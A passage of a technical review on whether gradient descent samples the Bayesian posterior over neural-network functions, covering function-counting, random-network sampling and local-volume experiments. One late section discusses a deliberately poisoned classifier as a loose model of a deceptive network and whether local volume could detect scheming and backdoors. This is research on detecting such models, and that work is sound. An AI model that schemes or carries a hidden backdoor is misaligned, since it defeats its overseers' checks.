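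The film-review figures are based on only 2,200 training runs and 26,000 posterior samples, and samples of that size would overlap imperfectly even if they came from one distribution. The radar result is harder to interpret because Adam found almost no functions outside the posterior sample, yet functions that together hold more than half of the posterior probability never appeared in training. Taken at face value, this means Adam concentrates on a narrower set of functions than the posterior does, the reverse of the pattern for digits. Mingard and colleagues describe the radar correlation as "fairly good" for this level of sampling.

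The correlations were also strong with cross-entropy loss. The raw estimates from expectation propagation were too low, so the researchers multiplied them by a constant that made the probabilities of the functions found by training sum to one. The constant was 3.59 for the digits, 97 for the radar data and 115,000 for the film reviews. This rescaling preserves the ratios between functions, so the plots still show whether the probabilities rise and fall together. They can't show whether the posterior puts much of its weight on functions that training never finds, because the researchers rescaled on the assumption that it doesn't. Sampling had supported that assumption for the digits, but for the radar data and film reviews, shared functions have only about half of the posterior probability in the table.

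Mingard and colleagues also compared both distributions with the neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent on an infinitely wide network. The mean errors were similar, at 1.69% for the tangent kernel, 1.61% for the Gaussian process and 1.88% for SGD, but the distributions differed. Ten million samples from the tangent kernel missed functions that held 22.5% of the posterior probability and 34.2% of the SGD probability, because the kernel put so much weight on one function with two errors. The finite network trained by SGD covered the Gaussian-process posterior better than the infinite-width theory of its training did. Mingard and colleagues called this surprising and suggested that the theory's assumption of an infinitesimal learning rate might be the cause. Whatever the cause, closeness to the tangent kernel can't explain why the SGD counts matched the posterior so well.

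### What weakens the match

The posterior doesn't depend on the optimiser, so if two optimisers find functions with different frequencies, at least one of them departs from the posterior. Mingard and colleagues trained the digit network with cross-entropy loss and batches of 128 images. The mean test error was 1.02% with RMSprop, 1.23% with Adadelta, 2.20% with Adam and 2.63% with Adagrad. Adam and Adagrad found similar sets of functions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably.

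Batch size had about as large an effect. Adam's mean error rose from 1.13% with batches of 32 to 2.67% with batches of 512, and quadrupling the learning rate for the larger batches lowered it to 2.14%, as expected from Smith and Le's noise scale. But with squared-error loss the trend reversed and larger batches did better, so no general correction would turn posterior probabilities into training probabilities. Training for 64 epochs after first reaching perfect training accuracy cut Adam's error from 2.20% to 1.73% and reduced the scatter around the posterior. Stopping early therefore explains some of the gap, at least for cross-entropy.

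Mingard and colleagues call these effects "second order". Like the factor-of-ten standard, that description is fair when the question is why networks generalise at all. But when the question is how often networks find one particular function, a factor of two or three in the error rate makes the answer wrong, and the discrepancy grows when several images are involved. A function that makes three specific mistakes becomes eight times as likely if each mistake becomes twice as likely.

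Less training data also weakened the match. With squared error, posterior sampling found functions that accounted for nearly all of Adagrad's probability when the training set had 10,000 digits, but only about 40% when it had 1,000. Part of that drop comes from comparing finite samples. Adam made about 6.65 errors per 100 test images after training on 1,000 digits, and there are more than a billion ways to mislabel six images out of 100. When probability spreads over so many functions, two samples will share few of them even if they come from the same distribution.

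Label noise caused by far the largest gap between SGD and the posterior. Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels and tested on 50 images. Posterior samples averaged 5.80% error and SGD-trained networks 13.4%, more than twice as much. Without the noise, SGD had done slightly better than the posterior on the same images, at 2.64% against 3.22%. The gap under label noise is not an artifact of counting how often each function appears, because average error does not depend on finding the same function twice. SGD still found functions holding 99.3% of the posterior probability, but only 24.3% of SGD runs ended at functions that posterior sampling also found.

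Mingard and colleagues use this result to support the basin heuristic. The result fits that account, but the posterior here is that of an infinitely wide network. The posterior of the finite network that SGD trained might spread out more when it has to fit noisy labels, in which case SGD could be closer to it than the figures suggest. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the good match on clean digits doesn't carry over to data with many wrong labels.

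### How much could the counts reveal?

The infinite-width approximation also weakens the clean-data results. The group had tested it from the start, but only on a small scale. In 2018 Valle Pérez and colleagues drew ten million random parameter settings for a finite network with two hidden layers of 784 units and counted how often each labelling of ten digit images appeared. The frequencies agreed very well with the Gaussian process, but ten images allow only 1,024 labellings, and the test involved no training data. The later work used wide layers partly to keep the approximation good, so the best evidence comes from networks for which it was likely to hold.

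Mingard and colleagues tested this more directly on the Boolean network. They sampled the finite network's exact posterior, without a Gaussian process, by applying the guess-and-check procedure described earlier to ten billion random weight settings, with 32 of the 128 inputs as the training set. They now defined functions on all 128 inputs. For each of the seven target functions they tried, the posterior and SGD frequencies of these functions were correlated and had a similar order of magnitude. With cross-entropy loss, SGD consistently found the most likely functions about twice as often as the posterior predicted.

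This is the cleanest test of the hypothesis in the paper, but it required simple targets. Guessing the 32 labels by coin flip would succeed about twice in ten billion attempts, far too rarely to estimate any probabilities, so Mingard and colleagues chose targets that random networks produce reasonably often. The three they show in detail have complexities of 28, 28 and 35, compared with 84 for the target in the 2018 comparison. The prior strongly favours the right answer for all of these simple targets, which is when the basin heuristic predicts the best agreement.

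Direct sampling also revealed an error in the approximations. In 2018, Valle Pérez and colleagues thought that expectation propagation overestimated probabilities. Comparison with exact samples showed that its estimates were accurate for the simplest targets but far too low for more complex ones. For the most complex targets, sampling from the approximate posterior never returned the same function twice. Squared-error sampling did much better, which is another reason to rely on the squared-error comparisons. The size of the error in the cross-entropy estimates for larger networks remains unknown.

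Another problem is that 100 test images capture only a small part of what a network does. Mingard and colleagues describe this as deliberate coarse-graining, and they found similar results with a second set of 100 images. They also propose estimating probabilities for larger test sets by multiplying those from smaller ones, which works if networks err on each image independently. The independence held for the common functions they could check. But multiplication also compounds any discrepancy between training and the posterior. If the two differ by a factor of two on each set of 100 images, they differ by a factor of four on two sets and about 1,000 on ten.

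Using two classes matters less in itself, though it makes each function appear more often and easier to count. With ten classes, a mislabelled image could receive any of nine wrong labels, so the probability would spread over many more functions.

Such counts cannot measure the probabilities of rare functions. To estimate these under the posterior, Mingard and colleagues generated artificial labellings with anywhere from 0% to 100% of the test images wrong and applied expectation propagation. The average logarithm of the probability fell almost linearly as errors increased. This is a very strong bias toward low error, because more than half of all labellings have between 47 and 53 errors and only about 10⁻²³ percent have three or fewer. As a check, they summed the estimated probabilities over all labellings, which should give 1. They got about 0.1, which they considered encouraging for a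 calculation over so wide a range. They made no corresponding measurement for SGD and write that they "can only conjecture" that it follows the same exponential decline.

That conjecture is plausible for functions that make many unrelated mistakes on test images, because each additional mistake lowers a function's probability under both training and the posterior. It is weaker for a function that differs from the common ones in one systematic way, because its mistakes would not be independent, and the extrapolation relies on independence. In the digit experiment, the posterior sample missed more of the training distribution than the training sample missed of the posterior, so the measured tail doesn't suggest that training is more selective than the posterior.

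### Changing the prior on purpose

All the experiments so far share a weakness that the group later acknowledged. Almost any way of drawing random weights gives a network with ReLU units the same preference for simple functions, so nobody could weaken the preference and watch what training did. Good generalisation could have come from some other property of the network. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, got around this with tanh units, which squash any input to a value between −1 and 1. The core experiments go back to a 2023 preprint, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*

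In a deep tanh network, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer once the spread of the random weights, σ_w, is large enough. In this chaotic regime, the prior favours simple functions less. The researchers compared σ_w = 1 with σ_w = 8 on the seven-input Boolean task, using networks with ten layers of 40 units each. They trained each version from 1,000 random starts with advSGD on 64 of the 128 inputs. The σ_w = 8 networks did much worse on simple targets, and both versions did badly on very complex ones. A learner that picked at random from the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training set did no better than chance.

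A surprisingly small change in the prior is enough to favor complicated functions. Even at σ_w = 8, the simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function. But the number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K. At σ_w = 1, the probability of each function falls like 2^−K, so the two effects cancel and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. If the probability fell only like 2^(−0.8K), functions of complexity 120 would together be about a million times more likely than those of complexity 20. A learner with that prior would mostly return complicated functions that fit the examples.

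Mingard, Rees and colleagues then predicted the outcome of training from the prior alone. Averaged over training sets of size m, a function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits the whole set with probability of about (1 − ε)^m. For a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs, the chance of fitting 64 examples is about 0.1%. Grouping functions by complexity gives

P(K|S) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε(K))^m

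where P(K) is the total prior probability of functions of complexity K, and (1 − ε(K))^m is an average over the five most accurate functions at that complexity. P(K) comes from random networks and ε(K) from the target function, so nothing in the prediction depends on SGD. It reproduced the main trends in the complexity of the networks that SGD returned, for three targets, several training-set sizes and both values of σ_w. Using the single best function or the best 50 instead of five changed little.

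This is better evidence of cause than the earlier correlations, because the researchers changed the prior and the trained networks changed with it. In a related test with 100 training inputs, 10,000 samples included no solution of complexity below about 70 for σ_w = 8, and none above about 70 for σ_w = 1. However, training starts from weights drawn with the same spread, so raising σ_w changes both the prior and the starting points, and these results can't separate the effect of the prior from an effect on the path SGD takes. The prediction also gives only the share of runs at each level of complexity, so two distributions could agree on it while differing widely in which functions they favour within a level.

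With real images, they could not calculate the likelihoods because the systems were too large, so they could only look for the same pattern as in the Boolean case. Networks with layers of 200 units, trained on 1,000 digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, made more errors as σ_w or the number of layers increased, and random networks with larger σ_w produced more complex labellings of the digits.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues also did not extend the claim to the large models now in use. They write that SGD probably enables feature learning, and that this probably helps explain why deep networks outperform other methods on large datasets. They also attribute much of the recent progress in foundation models, large general-purpose systems such as GPT-4, to biases that the optimiser adds to the initial preference for simplicity. If they are right, the match was closest in the networks where the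 optimiser's added biases mattered least.

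## Do random networks that fit the data generalise as well as trained ones?

Mingard and colleagues could sample the seven-input network's posterior exactly because the task was small enough to draw random networks and keep those that fit the training data. Other researchers have used the same procedure on images, comparing the test accuracy of the networks they kept with that of trained ones. A large gap would rule out the claim that SGD samples the posterior.

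Guess and check, which draws random networks until one fits the training set, gives exact posterior samples, but the number of draws needed rises quickly with the size of the training set. Each draw succeeds with probability P(S), so the search takes 1/P(S) draws on average. If random networks did no better than chance, fitting 16 pictures would take about 65,000 draws with two possible labels and about 10¹⁶ with ten. This limits the method to training sets of a few dozen examples.

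### The volume hypothesis

Some researchers already suspected that the choice of optimiser mattered less than people thought. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* compared thirteen methods of training an image classifier, eleven that use gradients and two that don't. All thirteen produced classifiers that did far better on new images than a linear model. The paper attributes this largely to the geometry of the loss.

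Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, went further and removed the search. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with just over 10,000 weights. They repeatedly drew all the weights uniformly between −1 and 1 until the network fitted its training set of 2 to 32 pictures from two classes of digits or photographs. Fitting the training set doesn't guarantee good test accuracy, because this network is large enough to label every training picture correctly and still get all 10,000 test pictures wrong. Yet the random networks that fitted reached test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD.

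Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis to explain this. Under this hypothesis, weight settings that fit the training data and generalise well fill much more of the weight space than those that fit it and generalise badly, so almost any search that fits the data will find a good one. This is weaker than the Bayesian sampling hypothesis because it allows SGD to find good functions in quite different proportions from the posterior. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose use the same name for the stronger claim that training also samples the low-loss settings in a "volume-sensitive way".

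Chiang and colleagues reported that random networks matched trained ones when they compared networks with similar losses. They first rescaled each layer to a standard size, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of a ReLU network by ten changes its loss but not its predicted labels. For example, if the correct label's score is 1 higher than the wrong one's, the cross-entropy loss is about 0.31. With the larger weights, the difference is 10 and the loss is about 0.00005. After rescaling, they sorted the networks into bins by loss and compared random with trained networks inside each bin. In slides about the paper, they state that SGD would do "much much better" without the bins, because most random networks that fit the data have higher losses.

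Suppose that 90% of the random networks that fit the data fall in a high-loss bin, where accuracy averages 80%, and the other 10% fall in a low-loss bin, where it averages 95%. Suppose trained networks have the same accuracy within each bin, but 10% fall in the high-loss bin and 90% in the low-loss bin. The two methods then match within each bin, but random networks average 81.5% overall and trained networks average 93.5%. Comparing within bins is a reasonable way to test whether low-loss networks generalise regardless of the method that found them. But the all-or-nothing posterior includes every network that fits, weighted by how often random draws produce it, so a test of Bayesian sampling has to compare the overall averages.

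For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues switched to searches that change one weight at a time or try random steps near the best weights found so far. The resulting networks also generalised about as well as SGD-trained ones. But neither search samples the posterior, and the researchers noted that these experiments don't directly support the volume hypothesis.

### Starting weights and the size of the loss

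Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment and traced the agreement to the starting weights. Weights drawn from −1 to 1 are much larger than those used in practice, which are usually set by Kaiming initialisation, a rule that scales each layer's weights to its size. Large weights produce large output scores, so the loss is already tiny once SGD gets the labels right. The gradient is then close to zero, because it is proportional to a factor that falls from about 0.27 when the two scores differ by 1 to 0.00005 when they differ by 10. SGD therefore stops almost as soon as it has fitted the data.

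One study trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 pictures of the digits 0 and 7 under each of several initialisations. When initial weights were drawn from the range −1 to 1, average accuracy on new pictures was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check, which draws random weights until a network fits the training data. With Kaiming initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check stayed at about 83%, more than four times the error rate, because the scale of a layer's weights has no effect on a ReLU network's labels.

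Another of Peleg and Hein's experiments tests Bayesian sampling more directly. They took random networks that already fitted the 16 pictures and used them as starting points for SGD. If SGD preserved the posterior, it would turn these exact posterior samples into other posterior samples with the same average accuracy. Instead, accuracy rose in almost every case, and the final networks did not differ significantly in loss or accuracy from networks trained from ordinary random starts. Some of this change comes from training for 60 epochs, well past the point where the labels are right. A graded posterior, which favours confident correct answers, would also give more weight to some of the networks that SGD moved towards. But the extra training doesn't explain the whole difference, because after one epoch, trained networks had losses similar to those of the random networks and were still more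 accurate at the same loss.

Peleg and Hein also disputed how Chiang and colleagues compared networks of different widths. Chiang and colleagues found that wider random networks generalised better at the same normalised loss, which they calculated after dividing the output by the size of each layer's weight matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). This size can grow with width even when the layer's effect on its input does not. For example, 100-by-100 and 400-by-400 identity matrices both leave every input unchanged, but their sizes are 10 and 20. Peleg and Hein instead divided the output by an estimate of how fast it can change as the picture changes, taking the steepest slope over all the training and test pictures. With this normalisation, wider random networks generalised worse at the same loss.

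To avoid choosing between the two normalisations, Peleg and Hein based their conclusions on plain test accuracy. They compared LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network. Width hardly changed the accuracy of random networks that fitted, or the probability that a random network fitted, but trained networks improved as they got wider. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Greater depth made random networks less accurate and less likely to fit, but left trained networks no better or worse. They attribute this effect of depth to the architecture. These results are for two classes and at most 32 digits or 24 photographs, which is about the most that guess and check can handle.

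### Measuring volume without guessing

Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, studied a small network that had to separate points on a spiral pattern. He used a method from physics that estimates how many arrangements of a system have a given energy, even when those arrangements are too rare to find by chance. He defined entropy as the logarithm of the volume of weight space with a given training error, training loss or test error. Among weight settings with no training errors, entropy was highest at a very high test accuracy, which rose with network depth.

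Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, extended this to four tasks. Their simulation moves the weights around like particles and steers them away from regions they have already visited often, which lets it estimate volumes that differ by many orders of magnitude. At low training loss, most of the volume usually lay where test performance matched or exceeded that of carefully tuned SGD. They call this the high-entropy advantage. The 2026 version in *npj Artificial Intelligence* adds that the advantage is larger in narrower networks and that, in one task, it had disappeared by a width of 1,000 units.

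This is good evidence for the volume hypothesis in the networks studied. But whenever the typical solution does better than SGD, it counts against SGD being a Bayesian sampler, because a method that returned functions at their posterior rates would perform the same as typical solutions. A related study, *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, found a larger gap of the same kind in grokking, where a network fits its training data long before it does well on new inputs. It attributes the gap to gradient-based optimisers "cooling" the network too fast, which traps it in solutions that don't generalise, much as a liquid that cools too quickly sets into a disordered glass.

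For handwritten digits, Yang and colleagues also used a network with far fewer weights per training picture than Peleg and Hein's. It had 362 weights for 250 pictures, or about 1.4 per picture, while the LeNet trained on 16 pictures had more than 600 per picture. With so few spare weights, a network has little room to memorise examples, so the weight settings that fit well probably have to follow the real pattern. That would make typical solutions accurate, but it doesn't explain why networks with hundreds of spare weights per example generalise.

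### Counting networks with binary weights

Pakman and colleagues proposed that the amount of training data explains the disagreement. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples and Yang and colleagues used many more, so Pakman and colleagues tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 pictures from all ten classes of digits or clothing. They allowed each weight only two values, +1 and −1. Their three networks have between 75,958 and 151,862 weights, so even the smallest has 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings.

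They sort these settings into cells by the number of training pictures, A, and test pictures, Q, that each setting labels correctly, and g(A, Q) is the number of settings in cell (A, Q). To test the volume hypothesis, they take the settings with no training errors and find the test accuracy at which g is largest, since a typical network that fits the training data has that accuracy.

A plain random walk through the settings would almost never reach a network with no training errors. If the walk favoured settings in proportion to 1/g, however, it would spend equal time in every cell, however few settings a cell held. The values of g are unknown at the start, so the Wang–Landau algorithm, which Wang and Landau introduced in 2001, estimates them as it walks:

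1. Start with g = 1 for every cell, an empty tally of visits, and a multiplier f = e, about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, between three and nine in these experiments, and work out the new network's training and test accuracy.
3. Move to the new setting with probability g(old cell)/g(new cell), or with certainty if that ratio is above 1. Otherwise stay put.
4. Multiply g for the current cell by f and add one to its tally.
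5. When the least-visited cell has at least about 80% of the average number of visits, clear the tallies, replace f with its square root and carry on.
6. Stop when the logarithm of f has fallen from 1 to 2⁻¹⁷, after 17 rounds of step 5.

A case with two cells shows why the estimates converge on the right answer. Suppose one cell holds 1,000 settings, the other holds one, and each proposal picks any of the 1,001 settings at random. From the large cell, the walk proposes the lone setting once in 1,001 steps. To spend equal time in both cells, it must also leave the lone setting once in 1,001 steps. It proposes leaving 1,000 times in 1,001, so it must accept only one in 1,000 of those proposals. Step 3 accepts them with probability g(small)/g(large), so the tallies even out only when the estimate for the large cell is 1,000 times that for the small one, which is the true ratio.

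Each step requires running the network on the whole training set and 10,000 test pictures. Pakman and colleagues saved time by keeping the walk among networks with at most five training errors and within a range of test accuracy about ten percentage points wide. They used trial runs to place this range so that it contained the peak. Four or six walkers covered overlapping parts of the range and sometimes exchanged settings. The researchers lined up the walkers' curves where they overlapped. The longest run took 969 million steps per walker and 645 hours.

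Gradient descent can't take small steps between weights of +1 and −1, so Pakman and colleagues trained their networks with BinaryConnect. It keeps a real-valued copy of each weight, runs the network on the signs of the copies, and applies the gradient step to the copies. The table compares typical random networks that fit the data with networks trained on the full batch, for the smallest architecture. The last column is the random networks' error rate divided by the trained networks'.

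| Pictures | Training set | Random | Trained | Gap (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

The accuracy gap between random and trained networks shrinks in percentage points as the training set grows, but it doesn't close. On the digits, the ratio of their errors rises. The random networks make 1.7 times as many errors as the trained ones with 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many with 600. The ratio is also higher at 600 examples than at 30 for the wider and deeper networks. On the clothing pictures, both the gap and the ratio fall.

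The trend is also less regular than the results for the smallest network suggest. Going from 30 to 300 examples narrowed the gap for all three architectures on both image datasets. Going from 300 to 600 narrowed it in five of the six cases, but in the sixth, the deeper network on digits, it widened from 8.3 to 12.6 points. When Pakman and colleagues trained with small batches instead of the full set, the gap widened slightly in three of the six cases over the same increase. Accuracy varied by several points between training runs, so some of these reversals may be noise. Any estimate of how many examples would close the gap would be a guess.

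Data size may not fully explain the earlier disagreement, either. Yang and colleagues used training sets of 40 to 2,500 examples, a range that overlaps with the one Pakman and colleagues tested. But Yang and colleagues' digit network had about 1/200 as many weights as the smallest binary network, so the number of weights per example could matter as much as the number of examples. Binary networks may also behave differently from ordinary ones, as Pakman and colleagues acknowledge.

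As the training set grows, the test accuracies of the networks that fit it cluster more tightly around one value, in every architecture and on both image datasets. With little data, the fitting networks vary widely in test accuracy and SGD finds unusually good ones, but more data leaves less variety to choose from. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) makes a compatible point about the loss landscape, that adding data changes which solutions have a large volume.

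### Why typical solutions can generalise, and when they don't

A short calculation explains why more data should help random networks. Suppose a random network computes the correct function with probability p. That function fits every training set, so P(S) is at least p. A function with error rate ε fits n random examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, as before. Averaged over training sets, the posterior probability of all the functions with error above ε is therefore at most

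(1 − ε)ⁿ / p

Pakman and colleagues credit this argument to Buzaglo and colleagues, in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-Uniform Bias* (2024), and to separate work by Berchenko. They explain that guess and check tries about 1/p functions before it stops, so it learns as if it were choosing from a list of that length. The number of weights doesn't appear in the bound.

The number of examples that is enough for good generalisation depends on how many weights must take particular values. Buzaglo and colleagues study labels that a narrow network could have produced. A wider network can compute the same function in many ways, because most of its weights are redundant. Suppose only 300 of the 75,958 binary weights have to be exactly right, so that p is 2⁻³⁰⁰. Then about 4,100 examples are enough to push the posterior probability of functions with more than 5% error below 1%. If all the weights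 had to be right, the sufficient number would be about a million. This shows how a random network with many more weights than examples can generalise, but it doesn't show whether SGD needs fewer examples.

Alexander and colleagues proved that typical solutions can also fail to generalise in matrix factorisation, a setting simple enough for exact theorems. The "network" is a product of several weight matrices, and the aim is to recover a whole target matrix, with only a few measurements of it as training data. For example, if a two-by-two matrix has rank one, its rows are multiples of each other. If its first row is 2 and 4 and its second row starts with 3, the missing entry must be 6.

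We can multiply a two-by-k matrix of random weights by a k-by-two one and keep the product only if the three known entries are right. If k is 1, the product has rank one, so the missing entry is always 6. As k grows, each entry becomes a sum of many independent terms, and the four entries approach independent bell curves, so in the limit the three known entries give no information about the fourth. Alexander and colleagues prove that as width grows at fixed depth, guess and check does no better on the unmeasured part than a random draw that ignores the data, whereas gradient descent can still recover the target. In this setting the volume hypothesis fails for networks that are wide relative to their depth.

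Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices tends to stretch inputs much more in one direction than in any other, so it is close to rank one. Deep random networks that fit the measurements therefore fill in the missing entry almost correctly, and Alexander and colleagues prove that they approach perfect generalisation as depth grows. The result depends on the target also being close to rank one. This may be why depth helped Zhang's random networks on the spirals, hurt Peleg and Hein's on images, and had mixed effects in Pakman and colleagues' experiments.

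The theorem on width doesn't apply directly to image classifiers. In the matrix problem, an infinitely wide network treats separate measurements as unrelated, so the training data don't help it predict the rest. Images resemble each other, and the Gaussian process of an infinitely wide network uses those similarities to predict new labels. The accuracy of Peleg and Hein's random networks didn't fall towards chance as width increased, and Pakman and colleagues' random networks became slightly more accurate in almost every case. The theorem does show that gradient descent can learn structure that the prior doesn't favour. Where that happens, posterior probabilities would be poor predictors of what training finds.

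Even if random and trained networks had been equally accurate, one group might have failed on slanted digits and the other on faint ones. Detecting this difference requires counting how often each group produces each function.

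## Do trained networks sit where most of the posterior weight lies?

When networks are too large for counting functions, researchers can still measure how much of the weight space around a single trained network gives almost identical behaviour. If training favours solutions that fill more of the weight space, this region should be larger around trained networks than around other networks that fit the data equally well. The comparison needs only a trained network and one other to compare it with, so it works on language models with tens of millions of weights, which are far too large for random sampling.

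### The space around one network

Scherlis and Belrose call this quantity the local volume. It is the probability that randomly drawn starting weights would land in a neighbourhood of the trained ones, where the neighbourhood contains networks with nearly the same outputs. They define "nearly the same" by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one input, this is the sum over possible outputs y of

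p(y) × ln[p(y)/q(y)]

where p(y) is the probability that the trained network gives to y, and q(y) is the probability that the altered network gives to it. Suppose the trained network gives a picture a 90% chance of being even and 10% of being odd. An altered network that gives 86% and 14% has a divergence of 0.007, and one that gives 85% and 15% has a divergence of 0.011. Scherlis and Belrose average this over a set of inputs and usually set the limit at 0.01, which falls between the two. The calculation uses no correct labels, so it depends only on what the network does.

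A network with altered weights belongs to the neighbourhood only if the divergence stays below the limit along the whole straight line from the trained weights to the altered ones. This rule makes the region measurable but excludes most of the weights that compute the same function. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with their connections, does not change the output, so a layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ equivalent arrangements, and a neighbourhood normally covers only one. Local volume is therefore much smaller than the prior P(f) from the counting experiments. It can still be used to rank two networks of the same architecture, because both have the same number of arrangements.

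### Why the estimate is too small

The method comes from *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*. It picks a random direction, searches along it for the distance r at which the network leaves the neighbourhood, and repeats this for many directions. In n dimensions, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ, just as the area of a lake is proportional to the average squared distance from a boat to the shore in random directions. Scherlis and Belrose show that with millions of weights, the estimate is almost always millions of orders of magnitude too small.

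Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, and its neighbourhood extends 1 unit from the centre along half of the axes and 10 units along the other half. Its volume equals that of a sphere with radius 3.16, the geometric mean of 1 and 10. But a random direction mixes all 1,000 axes, and the short ones limit the distance to the edge to about 1.41 along nearly every line. The volume estimate from a typical line is therefore too small by a factor of (3.16/1.41)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁵². With 3.4 million weights, the same shape would give an estimate 1.2 million orders of magnitude too small.

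The average over all directions would still be correct, but nearly all of the volume comes from a tiny fraction of directions that run almost entirely along the long axes, and no sample of feasible size includes one. Large overestimates are very unlikely, because the chance of overestimating by a factor of k is at most 1/k. The result is therefore effectively a lower bound, and the larger of two estimates for the same network is almost certainly more accurate.

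Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by stretching each random direction along the axes where the neighbourhood is probably long, measuring the distance, and then dividing out the effect of the stretching. In the example above, the right stretch would make every line give the exact volume. Nobody knows the right stretch for a large network, but the optimiser Adam keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, and a weight with small gradients can probably change more without leaving the neighbourhood. On a network with 4,810 weights, stretching based on these averages worked much better than no stretching. Surprisingly, the full matrix of curvatures barely helped, though it should have been the best guide.

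For Pythia 31M, a small language model, Scherlis and Belrose estimate that a random draw of starting weights would land in the neighbourhood of the trained network about once in 10^(3.6×10⁸) attempts. That is nearly 12 orders of magnitude per weight, although a standard 32-bit number holds only about seven significant digits. Either training moved many weights far into the tails of the starting distribution, or the estimate is still much too low, and it isn't possible to tell which from the number alone. Scherlis and Belrose acknowledge that they don't know how accurate their estimates are. The figure also depends on the limit they chose to define the neighbourhood. The estimated volume shrinks roughly as the limit to the power n/2, where n is the number of weights, so halving the limit would remove another 4.7 million orders of magnitude.

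Local volume fell throughout Pythia's training, steeply at first and then smoothly. This makes sense if the negative logarithm of the volume is read as a description length, the number of bits needed to specify the network to someone who knows the starting distribution. A network that has learned more takes more bits to describe. The fall suggests that the estimator tracks something real, but it is little evidence about Bayesian sampling, since almost any learning process would shrink the volume.

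### What local volume can test

Scherlis and Belrose think the strong volume hypothesis, that training samples from the Bayesian posterior, is "likely false for real-world neural networks". Their quadratic example, described earlier, shows why it fails within a single low-loss region. Under the basin volume hypothesis, training can deviate from the posterior inside a region, but the total probability of ending there is proportional to the prior probability of its basin, meaning all the weights that flow down to the region.

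For gradient descent without noise, this second claim is true almost by definition. It is still unknown whether larger regions of trained weights are reached from proportionally more starting weights. Local volume can't answer this question because it measures only the region around one trained network. Scherlis and Belrose suggest directly estimating the prior probability of the starting weights that lead to a given trained behaviour, but they leave this to future work.

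### Networks trained to fail

Their main comparison uses an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. They trained one version normally and another with an added loss term that rewarded bad answers on a separate "poison" set of images. The poisoned network still reached a low training loss but did worse on new images.

At the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller local volume, with or without the stretching. Scherlis and Belrose measured this on ordinary held-out images, not the poison set. They found the same difference on clean training images, where the two networks behaved almost identically. So a network's response to small changes in its weights can reveal a difference that its answers on those images don't.

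The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, until about step 30,000, when its losses on new images and on the poison set began to diverge sharply. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the extra term at first just slowed learning, and a network that has learned less has a larger volume. A low volume can therefore indicate either a hidden flaw or more learning, and distinguishing the two required comparing the network with a normally trained twin.

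The poisoned network is only a loose model of a deceptive one. Its loss function directly rewarded the bad behaviour, whereas a deceptive network would have to arise from training that rewards only good behaviour. It also failed on ordinary new images, where a deceptive network would probably do well, since it would have the same reason to behave as it had in training. Deception may also reduce the volume by a quite different amount than poisoning did. Fitting wrong answers to particular pictures requires memorising many unrelated facts, each of which restricts the weights. A deceptive network could depart from good behaviour because of one compact goal, using the same reasoning that produced its good behaviour. How much this would reduce the volume is unknown, and the poisoning experiment didn't measure it. Scherlis and Belrose hope that local volume will eventually help to detect scheming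 and backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input), but they haven't tested it on either.

### Volume and the amount of data

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, used better comparison networks than poisoned ones. They trained networks on different amounts of correctly labelled data, then measured the volume around each one using the loss on a small dataset. A network trained on all 60,000 digits also fits any 60 of them, so it is a possible solution to the 60-digit problem. It labels 97.7% of test digits correctly, compared with 67.5% for a network trained on only 60, but it has the smaller volume on the 60-digit problem.

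This supports the idea that training tends to end in large regions, and it explains why training on 60 digits never finds the better network. It also shows that a large volume doesn't guarantee good generalisation. In four image datasets, the network trained on a given amount of data had a larger volume on that data than networks trained on more data. The volumes shrank as the training set grew. In one fully connected network on digits, the largest distance to the edge fell as the number of examples to the power −0.18, so 1,000 times as much data reduced the distance to about 28% of its original value. In a network with 100,000 weights, that would reduce the volume by about 55,000 orders of magnitude.

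The pattern did not always hold on two tasks, classifying points on a spiral and arithmetic modulo 97, where networks trained on more data sometimes had larger volumes than the one that training found. Fan and colleagues reply, correctly, that many small regions can together outweigh one large region. The differences were also comparable to the variation between random seeds. But the reply weakens the evidence from images, because if the hypothesis allows trained networks to have either larger or smaller volumes than their rivals, measuring individual networks can't refute it.

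The arithmetic task also showed grokking. Between 500 and 5,000 epochs, the training loss hardly changed, while test accuracy rose sharply and the volume steadily fell. We might expect the volume to grow at the same loss if longer training brought a network closer to a sample from the posterior, although many small solutions of the later kind could again account for the fall.

### The local learning coefficient

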